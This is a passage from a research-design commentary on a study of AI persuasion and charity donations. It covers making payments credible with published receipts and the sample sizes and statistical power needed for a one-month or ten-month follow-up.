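Participants need a reason to believe that the money is real. Before participants choose, the researchers can tell them where the charity's receipt will be available. They can then publish the receipt with the anonymous data so that anyone can check that the totals match. In the first set of results, the 4,020 people with a real bonus gave about £2,955 in total. Asking participants after the donation whether they expected the money to reach the charity would show how well this worked.

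The follow-up also needs a date and a sample size. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include theirs in their original plan. If a 12-point donation effect faded over ten months as much as their AI's effect on opinions did, 1.7 points would remain, and detecting that would take nearly 9,000 people per group.

A follow-up after one month is more realistic. If about 40% of the donation effect remained by then, as it did for opinions in the large 2025 experiment on political issues, the effect would be 4.8 points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,090 people per group. If only 700 per group came back, the power would fall to about 61%. The researchers should invite everyone, offer the same £2 with no new request, and state in advance that a null result would be weak evidence that the effect had gone.
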